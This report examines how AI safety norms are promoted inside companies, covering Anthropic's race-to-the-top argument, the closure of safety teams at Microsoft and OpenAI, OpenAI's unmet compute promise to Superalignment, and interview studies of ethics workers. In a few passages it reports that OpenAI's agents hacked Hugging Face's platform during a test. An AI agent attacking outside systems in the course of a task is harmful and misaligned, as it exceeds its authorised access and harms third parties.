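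OpenAI had reasons of its own, so this may not be simply a race to the top. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, recounts that in July OpenAI's agents had hacked the platform of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. Companies can also apparently copy a commitment faster than they carry it out. Mowshowitz found that the companies were not giving evaluators the full access they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

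### Whether the argument can justify anything

Critics object that a company could use this reasoning to defend any acceleration. If influence depends on staying at the frontier, then whatever keeps the company there counts as safety work, including a larger model, a faster release or a bigger data centre. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list of such steps by Anthropic, compiled by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin. It includes deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a revised safety framework with weaker commitments. Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack* calls the logic circular and unfalsifiable.

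A careful company may also make its rivals less careful. The forum discussion *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* includes the view that Anthropic's presence pushes OpenAI to release products with less care, "at least a little". Even a company that ignores catastrophic risk has ordinary reasons to delay a faulty product, and more competition weakens those reasons. In the example above, Anthropic would be the rival whose arrival raises another company's cost of delay from $50 million to $150 million.

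A different complaint is that Anthropic makes building AI respectable. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes the commentator Liron Shapira, who accepts that Anthropic's employees are sincerely worried. But he argues that if people this worried are building AI, everyone else will feel entitled to build it too.

Amodei replies that Anthropic has often made large sacrifices for safety. He answered Calvin's list with his own, which includes delaying the Mythos model, filtering aggressively for biological dangers, supporting a California AI safety law and refusing to sell to companies based in China. He has also said that Anthropic would stop if it could no longer build AI safely. He opposes a pause partly because authoritarian states might get ahead, and Anthropic similarly warned in June 2026 that slowing down could let "the least cautious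 actors" catch up.

Anthropic's sacrifices are good evidence that it does not in practice use the argument to justify everything. They are weaker evidence that the argument itself has limits, because the company chose each sacrifice and could have found a reason not to make it. Mowshowitz also thinks that other considerations compelled the company in several cases. The promise to stop would be more convincing if Anthropic said in advance what evidence would show that it could no longer build AI safely, and let someone else judge whether that point had come.

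The race-to-the-top argument depends heavily on how close to the front a company must be to influence its rivals. Calvin's list includes Anthropic's remark in the autumn of 2026 that "you can't do safety from second place". According to Mowshowitz, though, Amodei accepts that a company can race to the top from second place. If so, Anthropic could give up some of its lead without losing its influence, and the argument would not justify steps meant only to keep it first. Outsiders could then check the strategy by comparing how much of its lead Anthropic gives up with how many of its practices rivals adopt and keep.

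Setting an example may also fail even if the company behaves well. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. In one scenario, both players would prefer to pause, but each fears that the other will carry on. A trustworthy leader could help by reassuring its rival. In another, both players race because the winner's advantage is so large, and a good example would make no difference unless the payoff also changed.

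Amodei increasingly argues for using law to change companies' incentives. In June 2026 he wrote that the measures safety advocates had mostly pursued until then, such as transparency laws, were not enough. His September essay proposed regulation that would cover every leading American developer, including those unwilling to cooperate. The American Conservative objects that such rules would protect Anthropic from newer companies that cannot afford to comply. That is a reason to examine how the rules would affect small developers, but an advocate who hopes to align safety with commercial interest will naturally propose rules that her own company can accept.

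Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, thinks the companies waited too long. He told Axios that they had stalled regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

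## The position an advocate works from

A convincing argument for safety tests achieves little if the people who decide on a launch never hear it. Norm entrepreneurs therefore need an organisational platform, meaning the team, office, committee or outside body from which they promote a norm. Finnemore and Sikkink think everyone who promotes a norm internationally needs one. Inside a company, an advocate's platform largely determines what she can find out and whether anyone has to wait for her answer before going ahead.

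### Purpose-built platforms and borrowed ones

Some norm entrepreneurs work through organisations that campaigners set up specifically to promote a norm, such as the Red Cross and Greenpeace. Others work inside organisations with other purposes, such as the World Bank, which lends money to poorer countries for development. Those purposes affect which norms they can promote.

The bank's economists resisted antipoverty norms because they could not quantify the costs and benefits. They may have cared about poverty as much as anyone, but their profession had taught them to justify projects as "good economics", and they could not justify these proposals that way.

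Working from the bank also gives advocates leverage. If the economists accept a norm, it has the bank's money behind it, and a poor country that wants a loan has a reason to go along. A network of campaign groups has no loans to offer, so it has to persuade people, using information and its access to journalists and decision-makers. But it can promote any norm it likes, while advocates at the bank have a narrower choice.

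An AI company probably filters norms in a similar way. Its engineers are used to scores, so a safety researcher should find it easier to win support for a test that scores each new model than for a study of how a chatbot gradually affects users' friendships.

Advocates can sometimes change who does the judging. Finnemore and Sikkink cite Peter Haas's study of the Mediterranean clean-up, in which ecologists persuaded governments to create new agencies and staff them with like-minded ecologists. A safety team that hires its own members does the same on a small scale.

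A company's safety team looks like a purpose-built platform, but it is much less secure than the Red Cross because the company can close it the day after it objects to a launch. An army that resents the Red Cross's complaints cannot close the Red Cross down.

### What each position controls

The table compares five positions from which people promote safety norms inside companies. It describes typical cases, and a particular company may give any position more or less power.

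| Position | What it usually controls | Who can abolish it | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research team | Findings about the product, and whatever budget and computing power management grants | Management | It runs short of resources, or nobody acts on its findings |
| Review office | Rules, checklists and sometimes approval of launches | Management | Product teams fill in the forms and change nothing |
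| Safety officer | Advice to top management, and sometimes a signature that a launch requires | The chief executive or the board | The officer depends on the executives whose plans she judges |
| Board committee | Access to the full board, and questions that management has to answer | The board | Members know only what management tells them |
| Informal staff network | Information from many teams, and members' willingness to object | Nobody directly, though managers can punish members | It has no budget and no right to see documents |

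The right to delay a launch matters most, because it forces other people to respond. If a research team finds that a model is dangerous, the product manager can acknowledge the finding and launch anyway, but if the launch needs a safety officer's signature, the manager has to answer her objection or appeal to someone above her.

This right is less effective if the officer answers to the person she would be delaying. The best comparative evidence on such independence comes from banks, which employ chief risk officers to limit dangerous lending and trading. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. Their index included whether the chief risk officer was among the five best-paid executives and how her pay compared with the chief executive's. Between 1995 and 2010, banks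 with higher scores later had less exposure to extreme losses and higher returns on their assets. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that during the crisis of 2007 and 2008, banks' share prices fell less where the risk officer reported to the board instead of to the chief executive.

These studies do not prove that independence made the banks safer, since a cautious bank may both take fewer risks and give its risk officer more standing. The result also may not apply to AI. A bank's bad loans hurt its own shareholders, which gives them a reason to want a strong risk officer, but much of the harm from a dangerous model could fall on people outside the company.

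A board committee is less subject to the chief executive's control, but it is also further from the day-to-day work. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which describes how an OpenAI board member learned about a missed safety review. As she left a meeting, an employee took her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India, where Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT without completing a required review. Sam Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it.

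Staff without a formal position can occasionally stop a plan. Farrow and Marantz also report that OpenAI's executives once discussed playing governments off against each other to raise money, and dropped the idea after several employees talked about quitting. Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, says he was not serious about it. Such pressure probably works best when the company would struggle to replace the employees. It is also hard to use often, and a network will miss many plans if it can object only to those its members hear about.

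### Microsoft's ethics and society team

Microsoft's review office, the Office of Responsible AI, wrote principles and rules for the whole company, and its ethics and society team worked directly with designers to apply them to particular products. A former member of that team told Platformer that product staff would read the principles and not know how they applied (*Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*). The team designed a role-playing game, Judgment Call, to help designers imagine how a product might do harm.

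In 2020 the team had about 30 employees, including engineers and philosophers. A reorganisation in October 2022 cut it to about seven. John Montgomery, a corporate vice-president, explained the decision to the team in a meeting, and Platformer obtained the audio. He said that Microsoft's chief executive and chief technology officer were pressing to get OpenAI's latest models to customers very quickly. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he refused, saying the pressures had not changed. He also said the team was "evolving", because more of the work would happen within product teams. On 6 March 2023 Microsoft told the remaining members that it was eliminating the team.

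Microsoft said publicly that it had spent six years increasing the number of people responsible for putting its principles into practice. It also praised the team's "trailblazing work" (Meyer, 2023, *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*). This is consistent with Montgomery's account, since a company can employ more people on responsible AI overall and still close a team to move faster. Speed was valuable at the time, as Microsoft told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year.

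Most members moved to other jobs at Microsoft in the first round of cuts, so the company did not immediately lose their expertise. But those who stayed on the team said it had become too small to carry out its plans. Employees also thought that, without the team, nobody was responsible for making sure the principles affected product design. The headcount figures do not resolve that complaint, because they do not show what the additional people did.

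Even before Microsoft closed it, the team could only advise, while other people made the decisions. In 2022 it warned in a memo that Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions, could imitate living artists so well that people could hardly tell the copies from the originals. The team argued on business grounds, emphasising damage to Microsoft's brand, and proposed blocking the names of living artists. Employees say that Microsoft launched the tool in several countries without blocking them, while Microsoft says that it changed the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns.

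The Office of Responsible AI survived, perhaps partly because it was less of an obstacle than the ethics and society team. The office wrote general rules, which take little time from any single launch, while the team raised questions about individual products during their design.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, a longtime researcher. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to this work over the next four years. Researchers need computing power to train and test models, so the promise potentially put the team in a much stronger position than funding for salaries alone would have.

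Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported from six anonymous sources that the team never received anything close to 20%. It got its compute through the normal budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for more. One source said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%, and mentioned several possible readings. The table below sets these out, treating the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 as 100 units.

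| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Mostly in the last year | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 |

The most generous reading is worth four times as much as the others. In the first year, the team could have expected 20 units or only 2.

Four people told Farrow and Marantz that the team received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. That is a share of OpenAI's total compute at the time, whereas the promise was based on what it had in July 2023, so the two are not directly comparable. If OpenAI's compute had doubled since then (an invented figure), the team would have been receiving between 2 and 4 units a year. That would fall short of the promise on the first two readings but meet it on the third.

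However, the third reading depends on a large allocation of compute in the fourth year, and there is little sign that managers planned one. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she told him the commitment had never been realistic. A researcher said most of the team's compute was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The team's researchers believed OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

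OpenAI closed the team in May 2024, days after Sutskever and Leike announced their departures, and told the roughly 25 remaining members that they would move to other jobs in the company. Altman and Brockman responded to Leike's public criticism by describing a different approach to safety, with more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones. They said that safety work had to keep pace with each new model. The approach is reasonable, but it does not explain why OpenAI refused the team compute, because the refusals began while superintelligence was still the team's official subject.

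Kahn's sources thought Sutskever had been the only team member with enough influence to argue successfully for compute. He lost that influence after he voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and Altman returned. Five sources said the shortages then got worse. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. If so, even a co-founder's support had not secured what OpenAI had publicly promised.

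It is unclear how much of the work continued. OpenAI folded the team into its broader research efforts, according to a Bloomberg report that Goldman (2024) cited. The team had published one notable paper, in December 2023, on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one. Fortune (2024) listed its first author, Collin Burns, among the further researchers who had left by August 2024. OpenAI continued to study alignment (how to make AI systems behave as people intend), but no longer had a team with that deadline and that claim on its compute.

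### Later reorganisations at OpenAI

In October 2024 OpenAI broke up its AGI Readiness team, which advised the company on how well it and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system as smart as any person. The team's head, Miles Brundage, announced this and his own departure in a public post. He wanted more freedom to publish, and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI. The team's economists moved under the company's new chief economist, and its other members moved to various teams. Brundage said he was arranging to transfer some projects to the new Mission Alignment team.

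Altman had announced Mission Alignment a month earlier. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the team existed to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. TechCrunch, in a passage quoted by Ftrain, described the team's job as communicating that mission to the public and employees. Its work was therefore closer to promoting a norm than to testing models.

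By February 2026 OpenAI had moved the Mission Alignment team's seven employees elsewhere and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". Any AGI Readiness project that the team had taken over would have needed a new team for the second time in about sixteen months. By August Achiam had left too, according to a Financial Times report that ETV Bharat summarised in *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026).

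According to the same report, OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The team assessed whether models could cause catastrophes, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. The company called the change "streamlining" (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*).

OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team and says it has research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, who all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, points out that the two accounts agree on much of the arrangement. Senior staff in existing teams are responsible for each subject, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The dispute is mainly about whether these people still form a team.

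### Whether to spread safety staff around

Montgomery at Microsoft defended spreading the work across product teams, and OpenAI did something similar with Superalignment and perhaps with Preparedness. A safety specialist who sits with the engineers hears about a design while it is still easy to change. The engineers may also listen more readily to a colleague who shares their deadline than to someone from a separate office. If everyone comes to see safety as part of ordinary engineering, a company might eventually need no special team to promote it.

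The main danger is that the specialist now works for the manager whose launch she may want to delay. That manager assigns her tasks and probably influences her pay, and may well ask her to spend a busy month on something else. Specialists who are spread out may also see only one part of a problem each. In the original article, Constantin worried that no single team at OpenAI now had the whole picture of catastrophic risk.

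A shared manager outside the product teams reduces both problems, because specialists can take objections to her and she can compare their findings. OpenAI's account of Preparedness includes such a manager. Her independence matters a great deal. Chen reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (July 2026) that an executive in charge of both research and safety teams would replace the departing head of safety. Such an executive can order researchers to fix a fault, while a separate head of safety might only be able to ask them to. But she also has to deliver the research, so she may have to weigh a delay against her own targets.

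Companies that reassign safety staff could make their claims that the safety work is continuing easier to believe by saying who has taken over each task and whether that person can still delay a launch. If a company says only that everybody has kept a job, outsiders learn little about whether anyone is still doing that work.

### A group that lasted

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has outlived several of these teams. OpenAI established the group and the Preparedness team in the same document in December 2023, according to AGORA's summary of the *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. The group consists of leaders from across the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, it recommends which safeguards a model needs, management can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees these decisions.

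Unlike Superalignment, the group has a defined place in the model release process and needs hardly any compute of its own. A company that closed it would have to decide who should make the recommendations instead, whereas OpenAI could close a research team without changing how it released products.

The law now gives the procedure some protection. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how it manages risk, to comply with a California law and a European Union code of practice. The advisory group and several executives may propose changes to the framework. OpenAI must present important changes to the board's safety committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, and publish them with its reasons within 30 days. Removing the advisory group would presumably count as an important change, so OpenAI would have to explain it publicly.

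Finnemore and Sikkink argue that writing an international norm into specific rules helps it spread, partly because the rules clarify what counts as a violation. The same applies to safety norms inside a company. An employee who thinks OpenAI has released a model too early can point to a published procedure and ask which step the company skipped.

The group may also have lasted because it cannot stop anything by itself. Management can reject its advice, and the framework sends important changes to the boards for "oversight" but does not require their approval. The group's survival is therefore weak evidence of its influence. Better evidence would be cases in which management wanted to release a model and changed its mind because of the group's advice.

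In August 2026 OpenAI linked the pace of development to its safeguards. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons: the Hugging Face attack, and early evidence that OpenAI's Astra model might reach the framework's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. The new safety monitoring increased the compute needed for development by about 20%, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. This compute has a different purpose from the 20% that OpenAI promised to Superalignment. Still, the increase suggests that a company may find compute for safety more readily when it cannot comfortably continue development otherwise. The framework's threshold probably helped, but it is hard to say how much, because the attack had just shown everyone the danger.

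### Current arrangements at AI developers

OpenAI may be moving its safety reviews earlier. In September 2026, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method based on trial and error. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes how, by November, the company's safeguards covered research, internal use and public release. A reviewer who can delay training has more influence than one who first sees a finished model with a launch date, because by then the company has spent most of the money.

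Anthropic relies more on a single officer. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 required a "Responsible Scaling Officer" to approve training and release decisions and to tell the board about serious breaches of the policy. The company gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Being a co-founder gives him authority that other executives can't easily ignore, but he is less independent because he also helps to run the company whose plans he has to judge.

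Google DeepMind has used councils of senior staff. In April 2025 it described an AGI Safety Council, led by its co-founder Shane Legg, that recommends safety measures and works with a separate council that reviews projects against the company's principles. Like OpenAI's advisory group, the safety council gives advice, so its influence depends on what management does with that advice.

An ordinary engineer belongs to none of these bodies and has to reach somebody who does. Outside assessors now work within OpenAI, but if an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts the assessors from Apollo Research, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

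## What interview studies found about ethics work in technology companies

A company can have a safety officer, a review office and published principles, and still release its products much as it would without them. Outsiders can rarely see whether this is happening, so the best evidence comes from interviews with staff. Most interview studies concern "responsible AI", a label that covers fairness, privacy and transparency as well as safety. The studies contain little about catastrophic risks, but the interviewees, like any safety advocate, had to persuade a product team to take a precaution that might delay its work.

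### Policy without practice, and practice without result

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described how organisations adopt formal policies to look legitimate to outsiders, while much of the daily work stays the same. They called this decoupling. A school principal, for example, can introduce a plan to improve teaching but is rarely in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it.

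In 2012 Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two forms of decoupling. In policy-practice decoupling, staff don't do what the policy says. For example, a company might promise to test every chatbot for replies that encourage self-harm, but busy teams might skip the tests. In means-ends decoupling, staff follow the policy, but it does little to produce the intended result. This would happen if every team ran the tests, but they consisted of fifty questions that no distressed user would ask.

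Useless tests are harder to notice than skipped ones, because an auditor would find every form complete. They are also harder for an advocate to challenge. An employee who sees colleagues skipping tests can point to the policy, but one who thinks the tests are useless has to argue against a procedure that everyone is following correctly.

Bromley and Powell thought means-ends decoupling was becoming more common. As outsiders demand more transparency, a company that ignores its own policies looks dishonest, so it has a reason to carry them out whether or not they work. They expected this decoupling especially where results are hard to measure and where employees champion a cause that began outside the organisation. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* argues that AI ethics fits this description well.

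### Launch dates, metrics and reorganisations

For that study, Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin, Andrew Smart and Riitta Katila contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25. Most were current or former ethics workers at technology and consulting companies, the smallest of which had about 6,000 employees. Four worked in machine learning without a focus on responsible AI and gave some idea of how colleagues see ethics staff. All names below are pseudonyms.

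Ali and colleagues call these workers "ethics entrepreneurs". Most of them found product teams agreeable, but they lacked support from senior leaders, so they had little money and no authority to require changes. They had to rely on persuasion, and three features of their companies made that difficult.

Launch dates were one obstacle to ethics work. Sam, who had worked at a large technology company, recalled that teams were open to her suggestions but told her they had no time before the launch. Leaders had set the dates to beat investors' expectations. Teams also tended to consult ethics staff late, for instance after training a model, when changes were hardest to make.

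Metrics were the second barrier. James, a doctoral student, interned at a company whose business depended on keeping users engaged. He had to assess whether it should make its AI products more responsible by adding "friction", which would have reduced engagement. Nobody had to prove that engagement was harmless, but to convince the company to add friction, James had to show that leaving it out would lose more money than adding it. He never saw evidence that strong while he worked there, so the company went on favouring engagement.

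Some ethics staff tried to solve this by inventing their own metrics. But when they recommended tools for measuring fairness, engineers asked what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%, and there was often no clear answer. Widder (2024) argues in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* that relying on quantified methods risks making people's own experience of harm seem less legitimate.

The third barrier was constant reorganisation. James's team had three bosses during his three-month internship, and he could not find out which projects people had already tried. Companies reorganise to change direction quickly, but advocates without formal authority depend on personal relationships, and a reorganisation can undo months of work building them. Several other interviewees complained about this too, but the study was small, and James alone provides its clearest examples of two of the three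 barriers.

### Who bears the risk

Most of these companies had no procedure that obliged anyone to act on an ethical concern, so employees had to decide for themselves whether to raise one and faced the consequences personally. Companies were likely to judge employees on launches and metrics, so a product manager who stopped to investigate a problem could damage her career.

Dave had started the AI ethics work at his previous company. He left because he expected to have to be the whistleblower if a serious problem appeared close to a launch, and he saw no protections for him. He also thought companies put unreasonable pressure on ethics workers by expecting fairly junior people to tell a team to cancel its product.

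Many interviewees thought people from marginalised groups faced more of this pressure. Ayesha, a Black woman who had worked at several technology companies, said the colleagues most committed to the work often came from such groups, because they had experienced discrimination themselves. She felt she had to speak up when something terrible was happening and then stay gracious when people responded with hostility. Many interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist. According to *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, Google fired her while she was trying to publish a paper about the harms of ever larger language models.

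In *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025) surveyed 217 people who work in software. Of the 123 who saw ethical problems in their employer's products, 75 felt the company valued their opinions on the subject. Women were more likely to feel this than men, and Black respondents more likely than White ones.

However, the two largest groups in the sample were White men from richer countries and Black women from poorer ones, so the survey cannot separate the effects of race, sex and region. Perhaps employers in Africa, where a third of respondents lived, discuss ethics more. Most respondents also had ordinary software jobs. Someone whose job is to find fault with other people's products, as Ayesha's was, may well get a worse reception.

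### What worked

Ethics workers sometimes got their way. Kate, who had held several ethics roles, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams. She learned each company's jargon and offered to help the team make a better product, which in her experience everyone could support. Dave asked around to find out who had the most influence on a team and made sure that person was in the room when he presented his results. Managers also use these methods in issue selling.

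Gabriel, a philosopher by training, thought ethics reviews caused anger mostly because they came late. Interviewees had better experiences when teams consulted them while still deciding what to build, because the teams could then change direction without throwing work away.

The results of these methods depend heavily on who is involved, so the same concern might lead one team to redesign its product and another to do nothing. Some ethics workers understandably stopped dealing with indifferent or hostile teams, so the least careful teams may get the least scrutiny.

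A few interviewees worked at companies with a more formal process, in which every new product went through an impact assessment and "sensitive" products then needed a committee's approval. Interviewees generally liked this arrangement because it did not depend on anyone's ability to win people over. The policy brief *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) recommended that governments require companies to consider ethics early in a project. It also warned that a single rule for all companies could do harm, for example by forcing every platform to collect data on its users' race or sex.

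### Bugs and business models

Presenting an ethical problem as a quality problem works best when the product really is faulty. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 of them. They left "ethical concern" undefined so engineers could raise whatever worried them, then sorted the answers by how much of the company's business each concern called into question.

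| What the concern is about | Example from the interviews | What the engineer is asking the company to do |
|---|---|---|
| A bug | An error in a safety simulation for construction cranes | Correct a mistake |
| A feature | A boss who wanted an app to track workers, most of whom had it on their own phones | Give up something it wanted |
| A product | A model to find customers likely to take on debts they could not sustain | Cancel or transform the product |
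| The company's purpose | A firm that made payday loans | Find another business |

Widder and colleagues found that concerns were harder to resolve when they challenged an organisation's established goals. When a crane engineer raised a concern, several well-known accidents had already made everyone nervous, and the company investigated at once and found a data entry error. An engineer at a payday lender saw no point in complaining, because "you're actually asking to shut down the business". Engineers who needed the salary, or whose right to stay in the country was insecure, also had less power to insist.

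An earlier study by Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd (2019) helps to explain why bugs get so much more attention. They interviewed "ethics owners", people with titles such as responsible AI lead, at a large number of Silicon Valley companies. Stanford HAI's *Inescapable Logics and Unresolvable Tensions* (2020) summarises a talk in which Metcalf and Moss described three beliefs that get in these people's way:

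- **Technological solutionism** is the belief that technology can solve any problem. It makes ethical problems look like engineering faults, although many of the most stubborn harms come from products that work exactly as their makers intended.
- **Market fundamentalism** leaves it to the market to decide which ideas are good, so ethics owners often end up proposing only practices that don't affect profits.
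- **Meritocracy** attributes success to individual ability, and can make ethics look like a matter for each employee's conscience instead of the company's responsibility.

If this is right, then each time Kate gets a fault fixed by presenting fairness as product quality, she also confirms her colleagues' view that a product without faults raises no ethical questions.

Outside pressure can get a company to act on larger problems. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations, mostly in the United States. Fourteen worked on responsible AI alone, and eleven did so in their own time, outside their official jobs. Their organisations most often acted only when the press or regulators forced them to. Some interviewees used this pressure by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation,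 found out about a decision.

Rakova and colleagues also report some lasting successes. In several cases, volunteers investigated possible bias in a model that was about to go into use, and their results led the company to set up a full-time team. This gave whoever did the work next an organisational platform, though some of the volunteers had risked their careers.

### Norm antipreneurs

Sam's colleagues had no objection to her suggestions, but the launch date still took priority. A theory from international politics offers one explanation. *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change* (2015) introduces the "norm antipreneur", who defends an established norm against people trying to change it. A norm entrepreneur has to show both that current practice causes a problem and that the new norm would solve it. An antipreneur only has to defeat one of these arguments. Current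 practice continues until the debate is settled, so an antipreneur can also win by delaying.

One of the article's two main examples is whaling. The International Whaling Commission can change its quotas only with three-quarters of the votes. Commercial whaling was originally the default, so its opponents had to assemble that majority, which they did in 1982 when they voted to cut the quotas to zero. The same rule then protected the ban. When the article appeared, the commission had 89 members, split about evenly, so the whaling countries would have needed roughly 89 new members on their side to reach three-quarters. (The article gives 45, which would produce only two-thirds.) Japan's opinion of whaling had not changed, but it now had to campaign against the default.

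In most technology companies the default is to ship on time. A product manager who wants to keep that default has several options, some of which appear in the interviews. She can deny that there is a problem. Siva, a director at a large company, told Ali and colleagues that ethical issues rarely came up because the company was well managed, although academics had repeatedly criticised its algorithms for racial bias. The product manager can also object to the solution. Some teams expected fairness work to make their models less accurate, which Dave said did not happen in practice. Or she can decline to pay for new data, or promise to look at the matter after the launch.

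Antipreneurs also try to prevent precedents, because each one strengthens the new norm. A manager might quietly fix a fault that an ethics reviewer found but refuse to agree that the reviewer had the authority to delay the launch. The next reviewer would then have to argue for that authority again.

Product managers may act this way even when they agree with the ethics staff. Malhotra, Zietsma and colleagues (2021), in *Handling Resistance to Change When Societal and Workplace Logics Conflict*, studied elite law firms and argue that employees may resist a change they personally value because it clashes with how their workplace operates. If that describes Sam's colleagues, they already thought ethics mattered, so trying to convince them would have achieved little. She would have needed someone to change what the company expected of them.

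The theory also suggests asking for a rule that no product can launch without a completed review. A manager who wanted to skip the review would then have to argue for an exception, and any delay would hold up her launch. Several of the ethics workers envied colleagues in security and privacy, whose checks were already formal. A chief executive can introduce such a rule without a three-quarters majority, though she can also withdraw it.

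### What newer studies change

Researchers did most of these interviews before 2023, and AI companies have changed a great deal since. The most thorough update, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), reviews 161 studies of people working in the industry. Studies up to about 2022 mostly describe individual advocates who improvised, while later ones describe specialised jobs, regular procedures and company-wide policies. Some developers now test for fairness out of habit, as they would if they had internalised the norm. Good documentation counts towards some employees' performance targets.

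This trend could partly come from changes in whom researchers interviewed, because people with responsible AI jobs are easier to find once such jobs exist. One study avoids this problem by using interviews with the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023. The interviewees thought companies had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

More than 120 of the 161 papers, including some of the most recent, nevertheless report that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Many also describe leaders who resist this work when it would cost money or delay a launch. Olson and colleagues found something similar among software workers in general. Most said quality standards came first at their company. But of the 22 who said deadlines came first, 14 thought this interfered with handling ethical issues, as did 14 of the 25 who said investors' expectations came first.

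The type of decoupling seems to have changed. Companies used to publish principles that engineers had never heard of. Now engineers more often follow a procedure, but it is unclear whether the procedure achieves anything. In one study that Deng and colleagues reviewed, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then tried to justify the model with the measures they had picked. Others feared their work was turning into a box-ticking exercise. This is roughly what Bromley and Powell predicted. It is still progress, since a company that already runs tests can improve them, but an outsider can no longer learn much by asking whether the company has a procedure.

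Other employees may not be much more willing to object than before. IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports a 2024 survey of 421 developers. Over half regretted the social impact of something they had worked on at their current company, and most admitted they would ignore an ethical problem at work.

### Whom the studies miss

Many people refused to speak to Ali and colleagues because they had signed non-disclosure agreements or because company lawyers had advised against it. Such agreements probably cover the most serious disputes, so the interviews may understate the conflict. They could also overstate it, because unhappy people have more reason to volunteer. Widder and colleagues recruited engineers partly through online channels about software ethics, and they warn that their results cannot show how common any concern is.

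The studies also include far more testimony from advocates than from the people who turn them down. A product manager might say that she rejected a proposal because it was vague or would have made the product worse for most users, and sometimes she would be right. Without her account, readers would find it hard to tell a bad proposal from a good one that met resistance.

The largest gap in this research is at the companies that build the most capable models. Deng and colleagues searched for studies up to August 2025 and found that most did not deal specifically with generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. They name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as companies that still need study. Advocates there might do better than Sam did, because some of these companies recruit people who care about safety and say that safety is part of their mission. But advocates might also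 do worse, because competition there is faster. OpenAI's repeated changes to its safety teams suggest that at least the third barrier, constant reorganisation, exists there too.

### Whether it is all ethics washing

Ali and colleagues think it is too simple to call ethics teams mere ethics washing, because the interviews show that these teams sometimes change products. In their view, companies present ethics work as a structural reform when it depends on a few persistent individuals.

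Ali's team asked ten product managers at large technology companies whether they had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company. Six replied, and only one had. The sample was tiny and drawn from the researchers' own contacts, but a team that product managers don't know about can't be influencing many products.

The advocates' successes are also less impressive if the companies gave up little to make the changes. A company that cared only about its reputation would still correct a crane simulator. Cases in which a company gave up revenue or missed a launch date because of an internal objection would be much better evidence of sincerity, but the studies contain few of them. Companies could address doubts about their sincerity by publishing how many launches their reviewers delayed and how many features they stopped. A company whose reviewers had never stopped anything might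 have excellent products, but it would need to explain that record.

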